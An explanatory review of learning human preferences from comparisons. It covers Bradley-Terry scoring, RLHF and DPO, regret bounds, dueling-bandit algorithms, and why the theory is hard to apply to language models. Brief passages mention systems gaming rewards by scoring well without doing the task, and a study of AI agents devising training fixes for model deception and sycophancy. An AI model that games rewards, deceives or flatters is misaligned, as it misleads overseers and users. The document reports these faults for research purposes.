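# Provable and empirical methods for learning human preferences: how far theoretical guarantees reach in practice

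## How preferences are learned from comparisons, and what a guarantee promises

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits tasks where nobody can define success with a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Their developers apply preference learning late in training, when a model already writes fluently but does not reliably do what its users ask. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

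Learning preferences from comparisons is older than chatbots. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, and ordinarily a designer has to write the rule that assigns the reward. Such rules are hard to write, and systems often find ways to score well without doing the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that a system could infer its objective from a person's comparisons between behaviours. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games this way in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which applied the method to the language model GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions.

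Theorists who study the technique prove guarantees. Under stated assumptions, these theorems bound how far a method's result falls short of the best possible. Developers mostly try methods on actual models and keep what works. How useful the theorems are to a developer depends on exactly what they bound and on a few pieces of mathematics that both groups use.

### One prompt, two responses, one label

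*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on the output of many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another's gives Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, with a note that political positions change and the user should check. An annotator reads both and picks one. The training record consists of the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice. It does not include the reason for the choice or a measure of how much better the chosen response was.

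To learn from such records one needs an assumption that connects quality to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

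Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so annotators would pick the Zuma answer about 18% of the time. If the scores were equal, they would pick each answer half the time, and if the difference were 3, they would pick the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time. The model thus treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one shared score for each answer, and whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

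### Fitting the scores

The usual way to recover the scores is maximum likelihood: pick the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. With w for the preferred response and l for the other, this amounts to minimizing the sum, over all records, of

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

If ten annotators judge the same pair and eight choose A, the best-fitting difference d satisfies σ(d) = 0.8, so d = ln 4, or about 1.39. If all ten choose A, no finite d fits best, because every increase in d makes the data more probable.

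This trouble goes away if a chain of comparisons links all the items and each compared pair has at least one win in each direction. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that the data fail the second condition by n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L, where n is the number of items, L is the minimum number of comparisons for each compared pair, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of exp(r). For three items, κ = 4 and L = 20, the bound is about 7%. Bong and Rinaldo's *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives conditions for any pattern of comparisons, including cases where one item almost always beats another.

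A language model hardly ever produces the same response twice, so a table of scores is no use. Developers instead fit a reward model, a function that gives any response a numerical score. They usually take a language model, remove its output layer and attach a new one that produces a single number. The network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. If the score is a weighted sum of those features, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists. Most theorems concern this simple case, but in practice developers usually train the rest of the network as well.

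Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. InstructGPT's training procedure split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both this method and fitting the ranking directly converge to the right parameters. Fitting the ranking directly is more precise when data are plentiful.

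Whatever the method, comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the South African example leaves the predicted probability at 0.82. More generally, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predictions, even if the amount differs between prompts. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show that the first response is better than the second. Theorists handle this ambiguity with a convention, such as Zhu and colleagues' requirement that the parameters sum to zero.

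### From scores to a policy

In this literature, a policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. RLHF produces a policy in three stages, and Lambert (2026) gives their rough sizes for InstructGPT in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate about 10,000 examples of good answers, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and finally used 31,000 prompts to train the policy to score well on that reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that training a separate reward model lets developers test it on its own and use prompts in the last stage that no annotator has seen.

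The last stage does not simply maximize the score. A reward model is accurate, if at all, on responses like the ones it was fitted to, and a policy that wanders far from those may collect high scores for bad text. Developers therefore keep the policy near the reference policy π₀, which is the model before preference training. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

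KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving π away from π₀, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. Since the penalty is itself an average over responses drawn from π, the objective is one average, of r − β log(π/π₀). Now give each response the weight π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), call the sum of the weights Z(x), and define a new policy by dividing each weight by the sum:

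π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For each prompt, substituting this into the average turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ is the best policy.

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.600, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.154, gives the β = 1 column below.

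| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the best policy still gives the worst response 28% of the time, but its total score of ln Z, about 0.77, is higher than that of either extreme. Staying with the reference policy gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of ln 10, about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. Adding a constant to all three rewards multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, so π⋆ does not change. Comparisons cannot recover this constant, but it is not needed to find π⋆.

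For a real language model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute. Developers instead approximate π⋆ with reinforcement learning. They sample responses, score them, and adjust the network to make high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one step.

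### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, comes from reading the solution backwards. Take logarithms in the formula for π⋆ and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The term with Z is still out of reach. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels:

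P(w over l) = σ( β log(π⋆(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π⋆(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) ).

The three-response example confirms this. At β = 1, the log-ratio is 1.23 for C and 0.23 for B. The log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as do the rewards, and the predicted chance of preferring C to B is σ(1), or 0.73.

The last step is to put the policy under training, π, in place of the unknown π⋆ and fit it by maximum likelihood. The loss on one record is

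−log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) ).

Training starts with π equal to π₀, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If annotators prefer C to B 73% of the time, the average loss on that pair at π⋆ is 0.58, the lowest any policy can reach. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a counterpart of the form β log(π/π₀), for some policy π, that makes the same predictions, so this change of variables loses no generality. In effect, DPO fits a reward model whose best policy is π itself.

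DPO and two-stage RLHF therefore share a target. This argument does not establish which method gets closer to that target with a finite set of comparisons and a network that can represent only some policies.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Theorists use the word "guarantee" for at least four different results, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A guarantee about estimation bounds the error in the fitted scores. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights after n comparisons is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), up to a small adjustable term. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The constant grows quickly with the range of possible rewards, because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome carries little information. Their measure of error gives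 more weight to directions that the comparisons explored more often.

Developers want to know how good the resulting policy is. A second type of guarantee addresses this by bounding the regret after n comparisons, which is the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of a comparison policy, usually the best one. Good estimation does not guarantee low regret, as a four-response example from Zhu and colleagues shows. The true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so the fourth response is best. The data contain n − 1 comparisons between the first two responses and a single comparison between the second and third. The second response is worse than the third but wins that comparison with a probability of about 0.27. When it does, the fitted model tends to overrate a feature that the first two responses share, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response chooses one of those two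 and loses at least 1 point of reward. The expected regret stays above 0.1 however large n becomes. The estimation bound still holds because the error is in a direction that only one of the n comparisons covers, and such an error counts for less in the bound as n grows.

The same example also shows that a policy can be good even when a feature's weight is poorly estimated. Zhu and colleagues repair the policy with pessimism, which means giving low scores to responses that the data contain little information about. Pessimism lowers the scores of the first two responses, and regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The weight on the troublesome feature is as poorly known as before, since the data still contain only one comparison that bears on it, but the policy avoids relying on that weight.

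Both results assume the comparisons have already been collected. In online learning, the algorithm chooses which responses to show people while it learns, and the natural measure is cumulative regret, the total shortfall of the responses it tries over all rounds. If this total grows like √T over T rounds, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Such algorithms typically use optimism, which means trying responses of uncertain value to learn about them. Zhu and colleagues note that combining their estimation bound with optimism yields such an algorithm.

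An algorithm can end with a good policy and still have high cumulative regret. If it spends 10,000 rounds showing people the most informative responses and loses half a point each round, its cumulative regret is 5,000, even if its final policy is excellent. An algorithm with low cumulative regret can also end with a poor policy. A cumulative regret of 1,000 over the same 10,000 rounds is an average loss of 0.1 per round, so a policy drawn at random from the whole run will be decent in expectation, but the policy from any particular round, including the last, could still lose a full point. Low cumulative regret does not guarantee accurate estimates either, because an algorithm that soon stops showing poor responses never learns precisely how poor they are.

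The remaining type of guarantee concerns the optimizer. It shows that a training procedure reaches the minimum of its loss, or approaches it at a known speed. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* studies iterations that compute the maximum-likelihood scores, and convergence there means arriving at those scores. It does not guarantee that the scores are right. Suppose people prefer C to B 73% of the time, but only four annotators judge the pair. There is about a 6% chance that exactly three of them pick B. If they do, a perfect optimizer will correctly find that the best-fitting value for C's score minus B's is −1.10, which wrongly ranks B above C.

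Even with a correct reward, optimization can be very slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for policy gradient methods such as PPO, if the rewards of the responses a policy currently produces vary little, then the objective is nearly flat and true reward rises slowly, even when the reward model is accurate. In the three-response example, if the policy has one adjustable number per response, the first step on C's number is proportional to the probability of C times the gap between C's reward and the average reward. (The KL penalty has no effect on that step, because the policy still equals the reference.) With the reference probabilities above, the product is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If the reference policy instead gives A a probability of 0.998 and the others 0.001 each, the product is about 0.002, some 75 times smaller, although the rewards are the same and exactly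 right in both cases. A more accurate reward model is therefore not necessarily the better one to train against, and the best choice depends on the policy that training starts from.

### The usual assumptions

The theorems differ in detail, but most of them draw on the same five assumptions.

- Bounded reward: no response has a true reward beyond some fixed limit, which Zhu and colleagues impose by capping the size of both the features and the weights.
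- Realizability: the class of models being searched contains the true reward function or, for methods such as DPO, the best policy.
- A correct choice model: people's choices follow the assumed formula, usually Bradley-Terry, with the same scores behind every label.
- Coverage: the comparisons represent well enough the responses that a given policy, usually the best one, would produce, and theorists have several coefficients for measuring this.
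- Exact optimization: training finds the minimum of its loss, or comes within a known distance of it, in which case that distance enters the bound as an extra term.

Not every guarantee requires all five conditions. An optimizer can converge to the maximum-likelihood scores whatever process produced the labels. The estimation bound of Zhu and colleagues requires the choice model and realizability but not coverage, because it gives less weight to errors where data are scarce. Their regret bound for a fixed set of comparisons requires all five. Online algorithms need less coverage at the outset because exploration can supply the missing comparisons, but they lose reward while exploring.

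## The case for methods that come with proofs

Developers usually compare training methods by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's responses to those of a fixed opponent. A win rate describes one model, trained on one dataset and tested on one set of prompts, so it gives little indication of whether the method would still work with half the labels or on a different task. A guarantee can, at least in principle, help predict this, because its assumptions are the conditions under which the method works and its bound includes the number of comparisons. If a method with a guarantee fails, at least one of the assumptions must have failed too, so researchers can start by checking those. In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, the coverage assumption failed, and knowing this led them to fix the method with pessimism.

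Proofs can also show that a task is impossible as posed. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if people always choose the better of two outcomes, however small the difference, then comparisons may not determine the best policy. Suppose everyone ranks outcome C above B and B above A. One policy always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal chance. The better policy depends on whether B's reward is closer to A's or to C's, which unanimous choices cannot reveal, however many are collected. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, also show that a unique best policy may not exist when preferences are deterministic. The noise in the Bradley-Terry model is therefore useful, because the rate at which people disagree reveals how far apart two rewards are.

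*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that the RLHF objective itself needs justification. Most existing theorems show that a method approaches the policy with the best average reward after the KL penalty, but not why anyone should want that policy. The paper calls this a tautology. It adds that theorems about DPO and RLHF have different targets, so their bounds aren't comparable. The penalty weight β is another problem. In most of statistics, a penalty of this kind fades as data accumulate. But if β goes to zero, the best policy gives a single response to each prompt (always C in the earlier three-response example), which is undesirable in a language model. If β stays fixed, the policy remains tied to the reference policy however much data there is.

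The paper's alternative is to assume that an ideal language model π* exists and that people's choices reflect its probabilities:

P(A over B) = π*(A)^γ / [π*(A)^γ + π*(B)^γ].

With γ = 0.5, if the ideal model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, people choose A two times in three. This assumption leads to three training objectives, one of which resembles DPO and another RLHF with a correction that favours varied output. For the objective like DPO, the average KL divergence from the ideal model to the learned one is, up to a constant, at most

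(C/γ²) × ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, C measures coverage and n is the number of comparisons. Doubling the data halves the bound. The objective like RLHF has a better guarantee, and the paper offers this as the first theoretical explanation of a common empirical finding, that RLHF outperforms DPO.

Advocates of theory want this kind of comparison, but it depends on a strong assumption. The probability of an exact text falls quickly with its length, so under the formula a short answer would nearly always beat a long one unless γ is tiny. The theorems also leave out the KL penalty that the practical versions include.

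### From dueling bandits to trajectories

Most provable algorithms for preference learning descend from the bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must choose which to play in each round. In a dueling bandit, the gambler plays two machines at once and learns only which did better. Regret measures how far both machines fall short of the best one. In the usual model of the outcome, which Wang and colleagues trace to a 2009 paper by Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims, a link function turns the difference between the two machines' hidden scores into the probability that one beats the other. The Bradley-Terry model is the case where that function is logistic. Language models fit this setting well because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the prompt can be treated as the context of a round and each complete response as a machine.

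In reinforcement learning, an agent starts in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state, and continues for H steps. The record of states and actions is called a trajectory. A person compares two trajectories, which gives the algorithm one bit of information. The algorithm has to work out from that bit which of the many steps made the difference. It usually also has to learn how the environment responds to actions.

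*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee for this setting. Its algorithm maintains a probability distribution over possible environments and rewards. In each round it draws two samples from the distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and updates the distribution after a person picks the better trajectory. The samples differ most where the distribution is most uncertain, so the algorithm needs no separate rule for exploration. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that adds up over steps, and a linear link function, under which the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is one half plus the difference in reward. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it gives no bound for any particular number of rounds.

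Xu and colleagues supplied bounds for finite amounts of data. They aimed instead to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best, regardless of losses along the way. Their method treats each state as a dueling bandit and applies an existing bandit algorithm to it. With a simulator, the method can collect data in any state. Without one, it uses an artificial reward to steer the agent towards states it has seldom visited. According to Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, doing without the simulator increases the bound on steps by a factor of the number of states divided by ε but leaves the bound on comparisons unchanged, which is useful if human labels are the main expense.

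### One algorithm, step by step

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) introduced an algorithm whose outline recurs in much of the later work. It assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of d known features, with bounded features and weights. The features can describe the trajectory as a whole, so the score need not be a sum of scores for individual steps. In the simpler version, the algorithm is also given the environment's dynamics and can compute the average features of any policy.

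1. Fit the weights to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set, a region around the fitted weights that contains the true weights with high probability. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons have explored and wide elsewhere.
3. Keep every policy that could still be the best. A policy survives if, against each rival, its estimated score is no lower than the rival's by more than the margin of uncertainty for that pair.
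4. Among the survivors, find the two policies whose difference is most uncertain.
5. Run both, ask a person which trajectory is better, and repeat.

A small example illustrates steps 3 and 4. A prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and each of four policies always gives one of them. People compared A with B 100 times, and B won 73. They compared B with C 25 times, and C won 15. They compared B with D 16 times, and each won 8. The maximum likelihood estimate for B is higher than A's by ln(73/27), or 0.99. C's estimate is 0.41 higher than B's, and D's is equal to B's.

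The margin here for a pair compared directly n times is 4/√n, roughly two standard errors. (The theorem uses a larger multiple so that the margins hold in all rounds at once.) For a pair linked only through B, the variances of the two links add. C and D have never been compared directly, so their margin is 4 × √(1/25 + 1/16), or 1.28.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin | Can the lower-scoring one still be best of the pair? |
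|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.99 | 0.40 | No |
| C over A | 1.40 | 0.89 | No |
| C over B | 0.41 | 0.80 | Yes |
| B and D | 0.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| C over D | 0.41 | 1.28 | Yes |

The algorithm eliminates A and collects no more labels on it. Among B, C and D, the pair with the widest margin is C and D, so the algorithm compares them next. One comparison reduces that margin to 1.22, and ten would reduce it to 0.90 if neither is eliminated first. If C keeps winning, the estimated gap soon exceeds the margin and the algorithm eliminates D too.

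The regret bound follows from this rule in a few lines. With high probability, the best policy is always among the survivors. Any other survivor has an estimated score within one margin of the best policy's, and the estimate may be wrong by another margin, so its true shortfall is at most two margins. The algorithm runs the pair with the widest margin, so each policy's shortfall is at most twice the margin between them, here about 2.6. The new label shrinks that same margin. With d features, the estimate can be uncertain in only d directions, and a standard inequality shows that the margins over T rounds add up to roughly d√T, so the regret does too. Pacchiano and colleagues note that known lower bounds for linear bandits also grow like d√T, so no algorithm can do much better in terms of d and T.

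### Broader assumptions and fewer labels

The bound of Pacchiano and colleagues does not depend on the number of states when the environment is known, but it does when the algorithm has to learn the environment, which makes it useless for problems with huge numbers of states. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) removes this dependence. It assumes only that the true environment and the true choice probabilities belong to known classes of functions, and that some policy exists which no other beats more than half the time. The choices need not come from hidden scores. The bound depends on how complicated the classes are, measured partly by the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, for each comparison, two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ on that one. For linear functions of d features, it is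 about d. In the linear case, the paper also proves a lower bound that matches the upper bound except for logarithms and a factor of √H.

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, wanted an algorithm that was feasible to compute and asked people fewer questions. They fit the scores as before, add random noise to the fitted weights, and compute the best policy for the noisy scores. The noise is largest where data are scarce, so it replaces the search for the most uncertain pair. They then pair a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy, and ask for a label only if randomly drawn reward models disagree about the pair by more than a threshold ε.

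The threshold sets a trade-off between regret and the number of labels. If it shrinks with the number of rounds T as T^(−b), for b up to 1/2, regret grows like T^(1−b) and the number of labels like T^(2b). Ignoring all other factors, over a million rounds b = 1/2 gives a regret of 1,000 with a label in every round, and b = 1/4 gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 labels. An existing lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on these exponents. The analysis also led Wu and Sun to recommend comparing trajectories from the latest policy with trajectories from an older one. Christiano and colleagues drew both trajectories from the same policy, but as a policy settles down, the two become nearly identical and the label provides little information.

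The table gives the main assumptions and bounds, omitting constants and most logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and d is the number of features. T is the number of rounds, except in the work of Novoseller and colleagues, where it is the number of single steps.

| Work | Main assumptions | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | Finite states and actions, additive reward, linear link | Regret S√(AT log A), as T grows without limit |
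| Xu and colleagues | Finite states and actions, choice probabilities tied to differences in value | Comparisons: S times the cost of solving one dueling bandit to accuracy ε/H |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Logistic link, score linear in d known features | Regret κd√T if the environment is known; otherwise add H²√(SAdT) + H^1.5 S√(AdT) |
| Chen and colleagues | Environment and choice probabilities from known classes, with eluder dimensions d₁ and d₂ and sizes N₁ and N₂ | Regret √(d₁HT log N₁) + √(d₂T log N₂) |
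| Wu and Sun | Rewards and transitions linear in d known features, weights of size at most B | Regret ε√d T + d³H^2.5 g√T + d^8.5 H^5.5 g³; labels d⁴g⁴/ε², with g = √(κ + B²) |

The symbol κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function. The logistic function is steepest when two responses have equal scores, where the reciprocal of its slope is 4. The reciprocal rises to about 150 at a score gap of 5 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. Bounds that contain κ grow exponentially with the range of the scores, because the logistic function flattens as the outcome of a comparison becomes nearly certain. Chen and colleagues' bound does not contain κ, but with logistic choices their eluder dimension grows with the slope ratio, so their bound has the same problem.

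*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exponential factor can largely be avoided. Its algorithm picks the response with the highest fitted score, then an opponent that balances a high score against disagreement among plausible reward functions. The exponential factor remains only in a term that grows with the logarithm of T, so its effect becomes negligible over a long enough run.

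### Turning preferences back into rewards

Each of these algorithms needed its own proof, although ordinary reinforcement learning already has many algorithms with guarantees. Wang and colleagues found that preference learning can often use those existing algorithms.

Their construction is software that sits between the reinforcement learning algorithm and the annotators. It first fixes one trajectory, produced by a random policy, as a reference. It also keeps the set of all reward functions consistent with the labels so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the software checks whether the functions in the set nearly agree on how much better or worse that trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns the agreed difference without requesting labels. Otherwise, annotators compare the two trajectories repeatedly, and the software inverts the link function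 to convert the win rate into a reward. A trajectory that wins 73 of 100 comparisons gets a reward of ln(73/27), or 0.99. The software then discards the reward functions that do not fit the new value.

Every reward is off by the same constant, the unknown reward of the yardstick, but this does not change which policy is best. The theorem assumes realizability, a known link function whose slope never falls below some minimum, and a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. Under these conditions, the combination finds a near-optimal policy with exactly as many trajectories as the learning algorithm would need with true rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class, the minimum slope and the error that the algorithm tolerates, but not on how many trajectories the algorithm uses. The requirement that the algorithm tolerate errors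 is mild, because with finite states and actions, any algorithm that aims to come within ε of the best policy can tolerate reward errors of around ε/H.

InstructGPT's developers fitted a complete reward model first. Wang and colleagues argue that without a good initial dataset, learning the reward everywhere is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Their method needs rewards only for the trajectories that the learning algorithm visits. They also handle preferences that no hidden score can explain. In that case they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and they reduce this search to a two-player game. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports their general conclusion by adapting an algorithm that learns from one reward at the end of each trajectory. The adapted version learns from comparisons, with the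 same guarantee on the amount of data it needs.

So in theory, preferences are not a much worse signal than rewards. The main drawbacks are the factor for flat parts of the link function and the need to know that function in advance.

### Steps that are out of reach for a language model

Developers of language models already carry out a version of the first and last steps of Pacchiano and colleagues' five-step algorithm, but the middle three steps are a problem.

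To keep the policies that could still be best, an algorithm has to test every policy against every other. Even when the number of states is finite, the number of policies grows exponentially with it. The problem is far worse for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) allows about 10^470 possible 100-token responses to a single prompt. A policy assigns a probability to each of them, for every prompt.

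Another reason the most uncertain pair of policies is hard to find is that the uncertainty is a distance between the policies' average features, which does not split into a sum over steps. Reinforcement learning problems are usually tractable because the total reward does split this way, so dynamic programming can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action at each. Wu and Sun observe that the earlier algorithms assume a computation oracle, a subroutine that returns the answer, and that it is unclear how anyone would build one. Chen and colleagues say that their own algorithm is computationally inefficient.

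When the score is linear, the confidence set is an ellipsoid, and a formula gives the margin for any pair. A reward model whose whole network is trained has billions of weights, and nobody has a comparable description of all the weight settings that fit the data. Wang and colleagues' reduction removes the search over policies but still has to check whether all plausible reward functions agree, so it has the same problem.

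Wu and Sun's algorithm needs no oracle, runs in polynomial time and has a worst-case regret bound. No earlier algorithm had all three properties, even for finite lists of states. Its guarantee is hard to apply to text for a different reason, which depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action and the state is the text so far, every combination of text and next token leads with certainty to its own new text. Wu and Sun assume that transition probabilities are linear in d features, so d must be at least the number of these combinations, and their regret bound contains d³. If the whole response is one action, a few thousand features may be enough, but the algorithm has to find the highest-scoring of the 10^470 responses, and its running time is polynomial in the number of actions. For nonlinear models, Wu and Sun propose sampling reward functions from a posterior distribution,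 as Novoseller and colleagues did. Computing that posterior is the bottleneck, and the theorem does not cover the usual shortcut of training several models on resampled data.

Kaufmann and colleagues list among the theory's main open questions whether algorithms can avoid both maintaining and pruning a set of policies and relying on a computation oracle, without assumptions too restrictive to be useful. They consider the work of Wang and colleagues and of Wu and Sun promising. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 keeps no set of policies, but in every round it still maximizes jointly over all available responses and all plausible reward functions. Experiments on actual language models are needed to determine whether forms of planned exploration that need less computation keep enough of the benefit.

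## The case for methods chosen by experiment

In preference learning, working methods came before proofs about them. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's comparisons in 2017, two years before Novoseller and colleagues proved the first regret bound for comparisons between trajectories. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Zhu and colleagues published their bounds for fitted reward models the following year. Many developers are content with that order. They argue that the theorems rest on assumptions that are false for language models, and that they can usually answer a question sooner by experiment than by proof. They can also point out that the systems people now use came from simple methods run at large scale.

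### How RLHF and DPO spread

The best-known result of Christiano and colleagues was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI then applied the method to text. Its 2020 work on summaries, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, showed that training against a learned model of preferences could improve quality as people rated it. In 2022, labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. No theorem had predicted this result, but it was very useful to developers because preference training had done more for users than a hundredfold increase in size.

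DPO was published in 2023 with a proof that it has the same optimal policy as RLHF, but no bound on how close a trained network would come to that policy. Developers adopted it largely because it is easy to run. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr within months, and Meta used it for Llama 3 the following year, well before controlled comparisons had settled whether it beats PPO.

### Optimizers without their guarantees

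In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert observes that the field took its optimizers from reinforcement learning, but the guarantees did not carry over. The classical convergence proofs apply to a fixed reward that someone can write down, such as the score in a game. In RLHF the reward is a network fitted to noisy labels, and developers refit it as new labels arrive. Even a proof that an optimizer maximizes this reward would not guarantee that the result is what people want.

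Lambert has similar doubts about using a single score. The usual justification is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximizing the average of one utility function. According to Lambert, essentially none of the axioms hold for annotators. Their preferences drift during labelling and depend on the framing of the question. On complex tasks, annotators can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their preferences also mix many qualities that a single number cannot separate.

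A theorem may be a useful source of methods to try even when its assumptions are false. Pessimism, for example, came out of a proof about linear scores, and it may well help a large network too. But a developer who uses it where the proof's conditions don't hold has to run an experiment to find out whether it helps, so the evidence seems to come from the experiment rather than the proof.

### Trying things is cheap

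Some of these experiments cost very little. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a model to follow complicated instructions in 50 steps, with about $12 in fees for the AI judge that supplied the rewards.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods by experiment. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used benchmark scores to improve the method. At that speed, one GPU can test 48 ideas a day. Across ten faults, the best methods significantly reduced the fault they targeted. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer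 conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers did worse than the agents when given up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

The approach also requires that someone can measure the fault. The study covers ten faults, chosen partly because public benchmarks for many such faults already exist. It leaves out problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report.

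### What preference training now consists of

Laboratories publish little about their current recipes. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models is unknown. The individual parts of these recipes are easier to describe, using Lambert's account of the data business and the recipes researchers published for smaller models in 2026.

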